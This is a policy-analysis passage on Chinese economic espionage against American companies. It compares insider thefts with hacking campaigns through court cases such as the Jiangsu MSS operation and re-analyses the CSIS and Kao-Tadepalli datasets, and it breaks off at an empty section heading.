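The ITIF report of November 2025 explains well how insiders operate, though it does not count cases. It describes three forms of insider theft. Some employees take their employer's information with them when they leave. Others pass material to Chinese organisations while still employed, and some give another thief access.

Xiaorong You's theft took a good deal of planning. While still at Coca-Cola, she agreed with Liu Xiangchen to give stolen secrets to a Chinese company, Weihai Jinhong Group, and to work for it. In return, Liu would arrange for the company to pay her and to help her win a Thousand Talents award and a similar provincial one. In August 2017, the month she left Coca-Cola, she photographed the files on her screen and signed the false statement that she had kept nothing. In September she started at Eastman Chemical, where she photographed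 laboratory equipment in restricted areas so that Liu could see what machinery the process needed. When she learned that Eastman planned to fire her, she uploaded its secrets to her Google Drive.

The conspirators meant to build a business on the formulas. According to ITIF, You and Weihai Jinhong received millions of dollars in Chinese grants for a new company that would work with an Italian partner and compete with the formulas' owners in China and abroad. The case also qualifies the argument that an insider can take only one employer's secrets. The secrets You could reach at Coca-Cola belonged to six companies, including Dow Chemical and Sherwin-Williams, presumably because Coca-Cola was a possible customer for their coatings. An employee of a large customer may therefore have access to the secrets of many companies in an industry.

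Some employees plan their departure for years. Wei Pang and Hao Zhang completed doctorates at the University of Southern California in 2006. Pang then joined Avago and Zhang joined Skyworks, which both make components for wireless devices. They soon began planning to produce Avago's filters in China. Zhang told an official at Tianjin University that it would be best to stay at Skyworks long enough to "master the technology". Both men left their jobs in June 2009. The university advised them on setting up a shell company in the Cayman Islands to disguise where the secrets had come from. According to ITIF, the American companies found out only when Pang's former boss visited him in Tianjin and recognised Avago's technology in the laboratory.

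Xiaoqing Zheng, by contrast, stayed at GE, which had hired him in 2008 to work on turbine seals. The Thousand Talents Program selected him in 2012. In 2014 GE's security staff learned that he had copied 19,020 files from a company computer to a thumb drive, but he kept his job. The next year he founded a company in Nanjing that supplied parts for civil aircraft engines, and GE did not tell him that this was unacceptable. GE later found from public websites that he was working on the same kinds of technology for Chinese organisations as he was for GE. In 2018 he emailed hidden files to his personal account. A jury convicted him in 2022 of conspiracy to commit economic espionage.

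Zheng was protected for so long because GE had reasons to trust him. A security team that caught a stranger copying 19,020 files would presumably have cut off the account that day. An employee can offer an explanation, and the employer may want to believe it, because rejecting it means losing a senior engineer and perhaps starting a lawsuit.

In the remaining form of insider theft, the employee helps someone else get in. Weiqiang Zhang bred rice for Ventria Bioscience, which produced genetically modified rice for medical uses. In 2013 he helped arrange an American tour for a group of Chinese crop researchers. When they were about to fly home, customs officers found seeds in labelled envelopes in their luggage, and a government rice geneticist recognised that some of the labels referred to Ventria's products. The FBI then found matching seeds in Zhang's freezer. ITIF puts Tian Xi, who carried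 the malware into the French aerospace firm's Suzhou office, in the same group, though only Tian's case involved hacking.

ITIF separately discusses companies in the United States that hire people for what they know about a former employer. Several of these cases also depended on insiders. Shan Shi ran a Houston company for a Chinese manufacturer that wanted to make syntactic foam, a material used in deep-sea equipment. One of his employees, who had come from the foam maker Trelleborg Offshore, obtained three trade secrets from people still working there. Shi then recruited a Trelleborg engineer who had lost his job, and employed him through a second company to hide his real employer from Trelleborg. The engineer supplied four more secrets. A former employee who passes on confidential material is still an insider, so ITIF's three forms leave out some of the insider thefts in its own report.

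### Do insiders do the most damage?

The ITIF report claims in its opening list of key takeaways that insiders "remain the most damaging vector". The next sentence says that talent programmes have turned engineers and researchers into conduits for trade secrets, which explains why some insiders steal but not how much harm they do. The body of the report has no figures comparing the damage from insiders with that from hackers. It does call one kind of theft "uniquely damaging", but in a comparison of insiders who stay in place for years with insiders who take files to a new job.

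ITIF argues that a source who stays in the job keeps China up to date, while the files of someone who has left become outdated. Its main example is Dongfan Chung, an engineer at Rockwell and later Boeing, who offered his services to an institute in Harbin in 1979. Over the following years, he lectured in China on topics that Chinese aerospace organisations suggested, and passed them manuals through the consulate in San Francisco. When the FBI searched his house in 2006, it found more than 250,000 pages of documents from Boeing, Rockwell and other defence contractors. In 2009, he became the first person convicted at trial on section 1831 charges.

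But hackers can also stay in a network for years and come back for newer files, as Mandiant found with Unit 61398. So insiders' ability to keep China up to date does not make them more damaging than hackers.

A better argument is that a person can explain what the files mean. In 1987 a Chinese aviation company asked Chung for technical help with several problems, including the development of a space shuttle orbiter. The theft of DuPont's process for making white pigment shows how much buyers value this kind of help. Walter Liew assembled a team of former DuPont employees, one of whom kept supplying secrets until 2010. Liew's company delivered its design to the Pangang Group in 2009. About a month later, Pangang asked Tze Chao, who had spent 36 years at DuPont, to review it, and his suggested improvements drew on more DuPont secrets. Chao had earlier bid for the same contract, and Pangang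 had wanted his firm to have both DuPont's blueprints and former DuPont staff, evidently because it did not think blueprints alone would be enough to build a plant.

Insiders can also take things that are not on any network, such as Ventria's rice seeds and You's photographs of laboratory equipment. A hacker might have found a description of the rice or a purchase order for the equipment, but could not have sent the seeds to Tianjin.

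These cases are good evidence of what China wanted and how its officers tried to get it, but they are weak evidence of harm and don't quantify the damage. ITIF says that companies had spent about $120 million developing the coatings that You stole, but that figure doesn't measure their losses from the theft. The owners still had their formulas. They stood to lose sales to a new competitor, and ITIF calls that loss potential because the government broke up the conspiracy. The attempt to recruit an engineer at GE Aviation failed altogether. Yanjun Xu, the MSS officer, asked the engineer to copy a directory of the company's files onto a hard drive and bring it to a meeting in Europe, and Belgian police arrested Xu when he arrived to collect it.

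In the early 1990s DuPont wanted $75 million to license its process, and the Chinese government decided not to buy. Pangang's subsidiaries later signed contracts with Liew worth $24 million in total. This rough comparison suggests that stealing through former employees can be very profitable for the buyer. But hacking might have been just as profitable in another industry, and ITIF does not give a dollar value for what any of the hackers in its report took.

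Kao and Tadepalli come closest to having the data for a proper comparison. They estimate that successful espionage reduces a victim's revenue by about 40% within five years, and they know which incidents were cyber. They checked whether the losses varied with the damages the victim claimed, research spending in its industry and the industry's concentration, but they did not compare the cyber incidents with the others.

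## The view that insiders and hackers work together

Some writers argue that the same Chinese services use both insiders and hackers, and that a recruited employee and a hacker can help each other. Jensen told Congress that hackers often work alongside human sources, and his examples include the Su Bin case and a campaign against jet-engine makers. The transcript of a June 2026 hearing, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (2026), quotes David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, describing a broader campaign that "blends cyber espionage, human intelligence, academic collaboration, and commercial investments". Roll Call's *Underground hackers and spies helped China steal jet secrets* (2019) reports that the security company CrowdStrike described a similar system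 in the aviation industry, which combined forced technology transfer, joint ventures, theft by insiders and hacking.

These statements don't show how closely the two methods are coordinated. A service could employ hackers in one office and recruiters in another for years without both targeting the same company. Shedd's opening statement gives no example of a theft that involved both, and Jensen's summary of the jet-engine campaign leaves out the employees who helped the hackers. The court documents on that campaign are much more useful. The Jiangsu department of the MSS ran the operation, and federal prosecutors in California, Ohio and Illinois pursued it in separate cases.

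### The Jiangsu operation

The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Zhang Zhang-Gui* (2018) is an indictment of two MSS officers, six hackers and two employees of a French engine maker. The main target was a turbofan airliner engine that the French company was developing with an American partner. A Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable engine at the time. Prosecutors did not name the French company, but a later court opinion refers to it as Safran.

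By January 2010 the hackers had broken into the network of Capstone Turbine, a gas turbine maker in Los Angeles. They created an email account on its server and used it to test a phishing message. In 2012 they put malware on Capstone's website to infect visitors' computers, a technique called a watering hole attack. They also controlled capstonetrubine.com, which swaps two letters in the company's name, for use in other phishing emails.

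In May 2012 the hackers used a phishing email to break into an Arizona company that made parts for the engine. Liu Chunliang, who coordinated several of the hackers, gave another hacker login details and instructions for packaging files without attracting notice. Two months later someone used the same login and method to compress the company's confidential data. The hackers also wanted to break into a technology company in San Diego. Liu sent a colleague a news article about how Syrian hackers had broken into the Australian firm that managed the company's web addresses, and Liu's group later used the same method to hijack those addresses. As far as the indictment shows, they did this without help from anyone inside the companies.

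Safran had an office in Suzhou, in Jiangsu province, where MSS officers could approach its staff in person. In mid-November 2013 an officer met Tian Xi, the product manager, at a restaurant. On 27 November the officer told Tian that he would bring "the horse", meaning Trojan horse malware, that evening. He asked Tian to take some French colleagues out to dinner so that he could pretend to run into them by chance. In December he asked three times whether Tian had planted the malware.

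The hackers were trying to get into Safran by email at about the same time. In January 2014 the officer met Gu Gen, who managed IT and security at the Suzhou office, and learned that Safran was warning its staff about a fake email from top management. The officer texted Chai Meng, the MSS officer coordinating the hackers, to ask whether Chai's group had written it. Chai replied that the group had sent one pretending to be from network management. The two sides were in contact, but the officer handling the insiders did not know exactly what the hackers had sent.

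On 25 January Tian used a USB stick to infect a company laptop and texted the officer, "The horse was planted this morning." In February a Safran computer contacted a domain that the hackers controlled, and American investigators alerted the French authorities. When the French asked Gu to look into the domain, the officer passed its name to Chai. Several hours later, someone logged in to the hackers' account and deleted it.

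That September the hackers used one of Safran's web domains to infect a parts supplier in Oregon. They stole commercial data from the supplier until it found and removed the malware in May 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal*.

The indictment lists 13 companies whose computers the group hacked, and describes insiders at only one of them, Safran. Even there, prosecutors did not identify any engine file stolen through Tian's malware, or say whether the later attack on the Oregon supplier depended on it. The benefit of Gu's position is clearer, because the hackers were able to delete the domain the same day Safran began asking about it.

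### Xu's recruits

The officer who handled Tian and Gu was almost certainly Yanjun Xu. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* summarises the evidence from his trial in Ohio. Xu recruited people at the French company's Chinese site, told one of them to plant malware on a French colleague's computer, and followed the cover-up. The ultimate aim was to get into the company's network in France.

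Most of Xu's known work involved inviting foreign engineers to China. *United States v. Xu* (Davis, 2024), the appeals court's opinion, describes how Xu arranged for them to give paid talks, often with the help of the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics. Before a visit, Chinese experts discussed with Xu what technology they wanted. They then met the visitor and afterwards judged the value of what they had learned. While MSS officers took some of the visitors to dinner, other officers hacked or copied the computers those visitors had left in their hotel rooms.

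Chai Meng and his superior Zha Rong, who allegedly directed the hackers, also helped Xu recruit these visitors. This is the best evidence that the same people ran both methods. *Building China's Comac C919 airplane involved a lot of hacking, report says*, a news article on CrowdStrike's research, describes separate roles, with one lead officer running the hackers and another recruiting insiders. In the court documents, those roles overlap. For example, Chai coordinated both the hacker Liu and the insiders during the intrusion at Safran.

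Xu also had help choosing whom to approach in the United States. Ji Chaoqun met an MSS officer at a recruitment fair in China and moved to Chicago in August 2013 to study electrical engineering. Xu, who had first posed as a professor, registered him as an overseas agent in January 2014. According to an FBI agent's affidavit, *United States of America v. Ji Chaoqun* (McKay, 2018), Ji paid about $400 in August 2015 for background reports on eight people and emailed the reports to China as "midterm test questions". All eight people were naturalised American citizens born in China or Taiwan, and at least seven worked for, or had recently retired from, defence contractors that handled classified work. The reports came from three American websites that did not sell to customers in China, which may be why Xu needed someone in Chicago to buy them.

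Ji joined the US Army Reserve in 2016 and hid his contact with the MSS. He later told an undercover FBI agent that he hoped to become a citizen, get a security clearance and work for the CIA, the FBI or NASA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States*, he wanted a cybersecurity job at one of these agencies so that he could reach its databases. If the plan had worked, the MSS would have had an insider with the kind of access hackers seek.

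Xu's approach to GE Aviation began in March 2017, when someone from the Nanjing university contacted an engineer on LinkedIn and invited him to give a talk. The engineer worked on composite fan blades, and no other company had been able to duplicate GE's fan module. Before leaving for China, he copied five export-controlled training documents to his own computer without permission. He received $3,500 after the talk and understood the money came from Xu.

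The FBI interviewed the engineer that November, and he agreed to cooperate. When Xu later asked him for information about specifications and the design process, GE helped the FBI send Xu a two-page document with a warning label. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. Later he asked the engineer to bring the computer to Europe and to copy the files to a separate drive as well. Belgian police arrested Xu on 1 April 2018. He was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive.

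A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in 2021. He received 20 years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in July 2024. Another jury convicted Ji, who received eight years. Neither man served his full term, because President Biden granted both clemency on 22 November 2024 as part of an exchange for three Americans detained in China (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*).

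### The Su Bin case

Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, helped hackers steal from Boeing, though he had never worked there. From October 2008 to March 2014, according to Federal Times, he told two hackers which companies to target and what information he wanted. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack U.S. Defense Contractors' Systems*, one of the hackers broke into American companies' computers and emailed Su lists of the files and folders he had found. Su told him which ones to steal, then translated some of the contents into Chinese and sent the translations to his customers with detailed reports.

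Su helped the hackers choose which files to steal. A large company's network holds far more files than anyone could read, and a skilled hacker may not be able to tell an important engineering document from a routine one. Copying everything would also take longer and be easier to notice. Xu asked for a list of the GE engineer's files for a similar reason, although in that case the engineer was supposed to do the copying.

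The stolen information concerned the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Su pleaded guilty and received 46 months in prison. According to Courthouse News, he admitted stealing the data for financial gain. The case is therefore good evidence of how an expert can guide hackers but weaker evidence of how a Chinese intelligence service organises its work.

### How the methods join

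The most direct way to combine the methods is for an employee to let the hackers in, as Tian allegedly did. The San Diego charges are only allegations, but prosecutors also presented evidence about Safran to the jury in Ohio. However, the guilty verdict does not quite prove the Safran allegations. According to Davis, the jurors had to agree that Xu had joined a conspiracy and that one of its members had done something to advance it, but they did not have to agree on what that was. Some could have relied on the hacking of Safran and others on the approach to GE. Still, this is the best-supported example of an insider helping Chinese hackers, because the evidence includes dated text messages and a defence lawyer could challenge it in court.

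Other possible examples are weaker. My TechDecisions reports an allegation that IT staff at the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN body, covered up a hack. But employees may hide a security failure to protect themselves, so a cover-up wouldn't show that they were working for China. The copying of guests' laptops in hotel rooms is well supported, and it depended on personal contact because an invitation brought the laptop within reach. But a guest who didn't know about the copying was deceived, so the theft was an intrusion and not a case of an insider working with hackers.

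A person can also direct hackers to the valuable files. Su, an outsider, admitted doing this in his guilty plea, although his case still counts as an intrusion. An employee could presumably give better directions, but neither Su's case nor the Jiangsu operation shows one doing so. Tian planted malware and Gu passed on warnings, but the court documents don't describe either of them choosing files.

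Whether China uses stolen personal data to find recruits is less certain. According to CSIS, Chinese hackers took security clearance information from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), data on about 78.8 million people from the health insurer Anthem, and information on up to 500 million people from the Starwood hotel chain. Clearance files would help a recruiter find people with access to secrets, and hotel records could show where they travel. But this use is an inference from what the data contain. The Jiangsu operation doesn't support it, because Ji bought his reports from public websites in August 2015, after hackers had taken the Anthem and clearance data. Perhaps the provincial department couldn't get those files or wanted more recent information.

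Finally, hackers and recruiters might work separately and each obtain what the other could not. The Jiangsu department used both hacking and recruitment against some of the same companies. CrowdStrike lists Honeywell, Safran and GE among the firms that the department's hackers breached, and Xu cultivated employees of all three. The hacking in the indictment ended in 2015, and two years later Xu was asking about a GE component that nobody else could make. He may have been after something the hackers had failed to get.

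That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Xu had been inviting experts to China since 2013, while the hackers were still active, and neither the indictment nor the appeals opinion describes anyone turning to a recruit because hacking had failed. A department that wanted engine technology might have tried every method it had.

CrowdStrike's estimate of the benefit to China is also an inference. According to Computer Weekly's *Researchers reveal the cyber campaign that built China's new airliner*, CrowdStrike thought it highly likely that the hacking had saved two Chinese aviation firms several years and potentially billions of dollars. The article notes that China's CJ-1000AX engine resembles the Western Leap-1C in its dimensions and fan blades. But the Chinese government had asked for a domestic version of the Leap-1C, so some resemblance was likely even without theft.

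### How often the record shows both

Confirmed cases involving both insiders and hackers are rare. Of the 224 incidents in the CSIS survey, five seem to concern the Jiangsu operation and one concerns Su Bin, together less than 3% of the total. Counting the five Jiangsu entries as one operation reduces the total to 220. That operation appears to be the only one with clear public evidence of both an insider and outside hackers. The share of combined cases is then about 0.5%, or 0.9% if Su's case is included.

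These figures are a minimum, because other entries may involve an accomplice or an intrusion that nobody discovered. If investigators had missed an insider in ten of the survey's 104 hacking incidents, combined cases would make up about 5% of the total. The true share could be even higher, but the public record gives no way to estimate it.

The Jiangsu department used both insiders and hackers, but a low share is evidence against treating its work as typical of Chinese espionage. Xiaorong You and Walter Liew stole for companies, and nothing in the accounts of their cases suggests that hackers helped them. Most hacking campaigns that prosecutors have described needed no insider.

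The CSIS entries on the Jiangsu operation show how a combined case can disappear from a list.

| CSIS entry | What it describes | Apparent method |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Xu's attempts to recruit aviation experts | Insider |
| September 2018 | Ji's research on possible recruits | Insider |
| October 2018 | The indictment of officers and hackers over intrusions at aerospace companies | Hacking |
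| October 2019 | Hacking from 2010 to 2015 to support the C919, a Chinese airliner | Hacking |
| November 2021 | Xu's conviction | Not stated |

None of the five entries mentions Tian or Gu. Sorting the entries by method would give two insider cases, two hacking cases, one unknown and no combined cases.

Kao and Tadepalli use a yes-or-no label for whether a theft was primarily cyber, which would leave out either the employees or the hackers in the Safran case. A label for whether hacking played any part would be better, but it would still leave out the insiders. A dataset needs separate fields for insiders and intrusions, each with an "unknown" option.

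Criminal charges hide cases that combined insiders and hacking, because prosecutors need to prove only one route. In San Diego they brought only computer-crime charges, even against Tian and Gu, and listed the use of company employees as the last of seven intrusion techniques. In Ohio they charged Xu under the Economic Espionage Act. In Illinois a jury convicted Ji of acting as an unregistered foreign agent, conspiring to do so, and lying to the Army. A researcher who sorted cases by statute would put the work of one MSS department into three categories.

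When prosecutors have a strong case against an insider, they may have little reason to look for hackers. Xiaoqing Zheng, the GE engineer who hid files inside other files, argued on appeal that prosecutors had not shown that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated his theft. The court upheld his conviction, and Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer's Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024) reports that the law does not require such proof. Prosecutors can therefore convict an engineer of economic espionage without finding out whether an intelligence service was involved or also had hackers in the company's network.

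The Safran case might also have looked like ordinary hacking if investigators had found only the infected laptop and not Xu's text messages. In February 2014 American investigators knew that one of the company's computers had contacted a suspicious domain, but they probably did not yet know about Tian. According to McKay, the FBI searched Xu's iCloud account in December 2017 and found a database of his text messages. The texts about the "horse" presumably came from there.

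## How the shares change with what is counted

Which method is more common in the CSIS survey depends on what is counted. CSIS itself reads the list as evidence that hacking is more common. Insiders committed most of the thefts of technology from companies and laboratories, but hackers account for far more of the victims of those thefts. The survey has no figures on which method does more damage.

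### Recounting the CSIS list

This report's count starts from the main list in the later edition of the survey. The list contains 223 entries, although CSIS gives the total as 224. The count includes entries that describe someone taking, or trying to take, secret technical or business information, such as formulas, price lists or business plans, from a company or laboratory. Laboratories include universities, medical research institutes, national laboratories and NASA.

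This rule removes 79 entries. Some are easy to exclude, such as the balloon, the stolen relief funds and an attack that overloaded the software site GitHub with traffic. Others involve espionage of a different kind: CIA officers who sold secrets, break-ins at the State Department and the White House, and thefts of customers' personal data. The rule also excludes professors who hid their Chinese funding but were not accused of taking anything, and people who bought American equipment and shipped it to China. More than half of the 79 entries concern hacking, which is the main reason this count differs from the survey's headline.

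The next step is to merge repeated entries. Peter Kim, an engineer at the chipmaker Broadcom, has one entry for being charged in November 2021 and another for being sentenced in September 2022. Hao Zhang appears with Wei Pang in 2015 and alone in 2020. A couple who stole research from a children's hospital in Ohio appear unnamed in 2019 and named in 2020. Yanjun Xu has two entries, and the Jiangsu operation as a whole has six: the five tabulated earlier and Ji Chaoqun's conviction in September 2022.

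Hacking campaigns also appear in more than one entry. Three entries from December 2018 describe APT10, and two from 2017 describe a Chinese security firm called Boyusec. Four describe Unit 61398, counting its attack on the security company Digital Bond and the theft of 2,907 emails from the aluminium maker Alcoa, one of the six victims in the 2014 indictment.

A less obvious repeat is an insider case that CSIS seems to list twice, once as hacking. The entry for April 2019 blames "Chinese hackers" for stealing GE's turbine secrets, and it also appears in CSIS's separate list of hacking incidents. But prosecutors announced charges that month against Xiaoqing Zheng, who had worked at GE, and a businessman in China over GE's turbine technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former GE Engineer and Chinese Businessman Charged with Economic Espionage*. CSIS already had an entry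 for Zheng from July 2018, with his name misspelled. The hacking list also includes the cases of Janice Capener, who disclosed Orbit's prices, and two men who took microprocessor secrets from American firms, although neither entry mentions an intrusion.

After merging, the remaining thefts are hard to sort by method because many entries are only a sentence long. Insiders were clearly responsible for 26 thefts, based on descriptions of the person's job in the entry or in court records and news reports. In another 30, the entry names a person or company that took secrets but mentions neither hacking nor what access the thief had. Most of these people were probably insiders. Hanjuan Jin, for example, tried to leave the country with more than 1,000 copies of Motorola's documents, which an outsider could not easily have collected. A few may have been outsiders, such as Dong Liu, who "attempted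 to obtain" secrets from Medrobotics.

Intrusions account for 23 clear thefts. Another 31 intrusions are doubtful because hackers targeted companies or research sites, but it's unclear from the entry whether they wanted technical or business secrets, or whose secrets they took. These include a 2005 campaign against defence contractors and Army offices, the theft of F-35 data from a Pentagon project, and malware hidden in a popular PC tool to reach at least 20 technology firms. Nine human cases are doubtful for similar reasons. Noshir Gowadia, for instance, designed an exhaust nozzle for Chinese cruise missiles, but the entry lists no company that lost anything.

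| Class | Clear thefts | Doubtful thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Insider, access known | 26 | up to 9 |
| Named person or company, access not stated | 30 | – |
| Intrusion | 23 | 31 |
| Combined (the Jiangsu operation) | 1 | 0 |
| Neither (the Iowa corn seed) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 81 | 40 |

If all 30 people and companies in the second row were insiders, then insiders account for 56 of the 81 clear thefts, or 69%, and intrusions for 28%. Adding every doubtful intrusion and none of the doubtful human cases brings insiders to 50% and intrusions to 48%. Intrusions would then outnumber insider thefts only if at least three of the 30 were also not insiders. That is possible, but it requires resolving nearly every doubt in favour of hacking. Insider thefts on this list probably outnumber intrusions, perhaps by as much as two to one.

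Another researcher who applied the same rules would probably classify several entries differently. Merging also changes the shares, because it removes more than a quarter of the 32 clear hacking entries but only a fifteenth of the 60 clear insider entries. It prevents three announcements about APT10 from counting as three campaigns, but it also means that everything Unit 61398 did over several years counts as one theft, the same as a theft by one engineer with a thumb drive.

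### What the survey leaves out

The CSIS list leaves out more than 1,200 intellectual property lawsuits, about 15 times as many as the 81 clear thefts. CSIS does not say how the thefts alleged in those lawsuits happened, so any estimate of how including them would change the shares is a guess.

If a tenth of the lawsuits, or 120, concern employees who took trade secrets to a Chinese competitor, insiders would account for 176 of 201 thefts, or 88%. If all 1,200 instead concern copied products, misused trademarks and infringed patents, which need neither an insider nor a hacker, the "neither" class would rise from one theft to 1,201, or 94% of the total. The truth is presumably somewhere between these extremes, and some of the lawsuits must concern thefts already on the list. It's hard to think of a plausible mix that would raise hacking's share, though, because a company has to name a defendant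 to sue, and victims of intrusions often can't.

CSIS also left out many smuggling cases. A component bought under a false name and shipped abroad can be as useful to a Chinese engineer as a stolen drawing. If these cases counted as technology theft, most would belong in the "neither" class, and the shares of both insiders and hackers would shrink.

Counting the remaining excluded category, espionage against American firms and people inside China, could raise the share of either insiders or hacking. An American company's office in Shanghai or Suzhou has local staff whom an intelligence officer can approach in person, and computers that a hacker can use to reach the head office. CSIS doesn't apply its exclusions strictly. Its list includes Capener, who worked at a plant in China, and a man who exported $100,000 worth of American goods to a Chinese university linked to the PLA.

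Other collections count different things. Kao and Tadepalli leave out technology that foreign companies had to hand over to do business in China. That makes sense, because forced transfer isn't theft under the Economic Espionage Act. But a study of how China obtained a technology, not just who stole it, would have to include forced transfer, along with licensing, acquisitions and ordinary hiring.

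### Counting victims

Hacking accounts for a much larger share of the 81 thefts when each victim is counted separately. Three entries in the CSIS list cover 115 American victims of Unit 61398, more than 45 companies and agencies hacked by APT10, and more than 100 organisations hacked by APT41. These add up to at least 260 victims, more than four times the number of insider thefts even if all 30 uncertain cases are counted as insider thefts.

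Two more of the clear intrusions were nearly as broad. In 2011 hackers broke into at least 48 companies in the chemical and defence industries, and the campaign that Google disclosed in 2010 affected more than 30 other American companies. These five campaigns account for about 340 victims. The 56 insider thefts account for about 60, because most had one victim and a few had two. On these figures, hacking accounts for about 85% of the victims, compared with 28% of the thefts.

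The 340 is a rough total. The Christian Science Monitor's *Massive cyberattacks from China?* gives the same number of American victims for Unit 61398. But the figure for APT41 includes organisations abroad, and some of the group's targets were universities, think tanks and government agencies. Some companies may also be counted twice because more than one group hacked them. Even if the true number is half as large, hackers would still account for almost three-quarters of the victims.

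The total number of victims could also be far higher. In March 2021 Chinese government hackers exploited Microsoft's email software to steal data from more than 30,000 organisations around the world. That campaign is among the doubtful intrusions because the victims included law firms and policy think tanks as well as defence contractors and disease researchers. If the campaign were included, insiders would be responsible for about one victim in 500.

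This does not mean that hacking is 500 times as important. Some of the organisations may have lost nothing of value, and hackers broke into others, such as RSA, to reach someone else. An insider theft can also affect companies other than the thief's employers, as Xiaorong You's did. A count of victims helps a company estimate how likely it is to find an intruder in its network, but it is much less useful for estimating how much technology reached China, or by what route.

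### Counting data

The amount of data stolen at least reflects actual theft, and by that measure hackers would have a far larger share than insiders. But the total would count a terabyte of executives' emails the same as a terabyte of blueprints, and Unit 61398 collected both.

The amount of data stolen is a poor measure of its value, as two thefts from the American military show. In 2006, hackers downloaded between 10 and 20 terabytes from the Defense Department's unclassified network. In 2018, hackers took 614 gigabytes from a Navy contractor, including material on a supersonic anti-ship missile for submarines and a library used in electronic warfare. The first theft was at least 16 times as large, but the second was presumably more useful to most weapons designers.

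Source code takes up little space, but one theft of it had severe consequences. The Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel bought control technology from an American company, AMSC. In 2011, according to IndustryWeek's *China Wind Turbine Maker Guilty of Stealing US Trade Secrets*, Sinovel recruited an AMSC employee in Austria, who stole the source code that regulates the flow of electricity from turbines to the grid. The U.S. Department of Justice says the employee downloaded the code on 7 March 2011 from a computer in Wisconsin to one in Klagenfurt. Sinovel then commissioned turbines in Massachusetts that ran software compiled from the stolen code. AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce.

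The theft of AMSC's code is one of the best-documented examples of damage from a single insider, but it isn't typical. Sinovel was already a customer, and the code let it stop buying from AMSC. Losing those orders plunged AMSC into financial trouble, according to IndustryWeek. If a company that had never bought from AMSC had stolen the same code, the loss would probably have been smaller and slower to appear. The harm depended on who got the file and what they could do with it, and hardly at all on the file's size.

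### Counting damage

Kao and Tadepalli have made the best attempt to measure harm across many cases. They counted an attempt as successful if the information reached a beneficiary. By that standard, 126 of their 164 incidents succeeded and 38 failed. Among the incidents attributed to China, 103 succeeded and 26 failed, a success rate of 80%.

These rates apply only to attempts that became public. They may also differ by method, because agents can arrest an engineer at an airport before he delivers anything, while hackers usually have the files before anyone notices. Kao and Tadepalli do not give separate success rates for cyber and other incidents.

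To estimate the damage, they compared companies that had been targets with other companies in the same narrowly defined industry, from four years before the espionage began to ten years after. They could do this for companies with public accounts, and 108 of the 142 victims they identified were listed on a stock exchange at some point or belonged to a listed company. In words, their equation is:

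*log of a firm's revenue in a given year = the firm's usual level + the level of its industry that year + the effect of espionage that began k years earlier + chance*

The industry term keeps a recession in, say, the semiconductor industry from being mistaken for damage from espionage, because the recession also affects the comparison firms. Estimating a separate effect for each year also shows whether the victims were already in decline before the espionage, and Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that they were.

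After a successful theft, revenue fell by about 40% within five years relative to the comparison firms and stayed low for the rest of the measured period. Research spending eventually fell by a similar amount, but more gradually, and those estimates are less precise. The average declines over all the years after a theft began were smaller, at about 24% for revenue and 16% for research spending, and chance could explain the research figure.

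If Chinese firms and agencies tended to target companies that were about to decline anyway, revenue should also have fallen at companies where the theft failed. Kao and Tadepalli estimated an average revenue drop of about 5% at those companies, well within the range of chance. This supports their view that the stolen information caused the losses, rather than being a target.

But the check rests on roughly 27 companies, because only about a quarter of the cases at listed firms were failures. Kao and Tadepalli report a p-value of 0.003 for the difference in revenue between successful and failed attempts, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation. That figure is hard to reconcile with the standard errors in the same table, which would give a p-value of about 0.1 if the two estimates were independent. The difference may be real, but the evidence for it could be weaker than the reported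 p-value suggests.

Kao and Tadepalli also acknowledge that a badly run company might be both easier to steal from and more likely to shrink for other reasons. The two groups of companies did not differ significantly in size, research spending or profit margins before the espionage. This is reassuring, but only a large difference would have been detectable in such a small sample.

The study could also underestimate the damage, because its comparison firms are companies that nobody has publicly identified as victims. Most of Unit 61398's victims remain anonymous, so some of these competitors had probably lost secrets too. If their revenue suffered, the measured gap between them and the known victims would be too small. The sample also contains only thefts that someone detected and reported, so the 40% can't simply be applied to other thefts. Kao and Tadepalli say that the typical case may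 look very different.

The revenue losses also varied widely between cases. They came entirely from thefts in which the victim claimed above-median damages. In the other half of the cases with a damage claim, Kao and Tadepalli found no clear loss of revenue, so their study doesn't show that every successful theft costs a company 40% of its revenue. The losses were larger in industries that spend relatively little on research. As one possible explanation, they suggest that a stolen technology matters more where a company depends on it for years than where it would soon have been out of date.

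Kao and Tadepalli's estimates for whole industries are less secure. Their March 2026 draft finds that American exports in a targeted sector fall by about 40% over ten years, while their December 2025 draft put the fall at 60% using the same number of incidents. The estimate for company revenue did not change between the drafts. They describe the export effects as surprisingly large. The check with failed attempts also worked less well for exports, since Chinese exports rose in sectors where the espionage had failed. About a third of the product categories in the failed group were also in the successful group.

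None of this work breaks the damage down by method. Kao and Tadepalli's cyber labels would allow a comparison, though the two groups might be too small for a clear result. CSIS gives only a general estimate of billions of dollars for all commercial and technological espionage. Whether insiders or hackers do the most damage is therefore untested.

If hackers hit about 340 organisations and insiders about 60, the average insider theft would have to do nearly six times as much harm as the average intrusion for insiders to have done more damage in total. That is plausible, because many intrusions may have yielded nothing a competitor could use, while a well-placed insider knows which files to take. But a few very successful intrusions could have done more harm than all the insider thefts combined, and the public record isn't enough to tell whether hackers or insiders did more.

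## Which thefts come to light

All these counts cover only thefts that somebody discovered and made public. If hacks and insider thefts become public at different rates, the counts overstate the share of the method that becomes public more often. This bias could be large enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

### Correcting for detection

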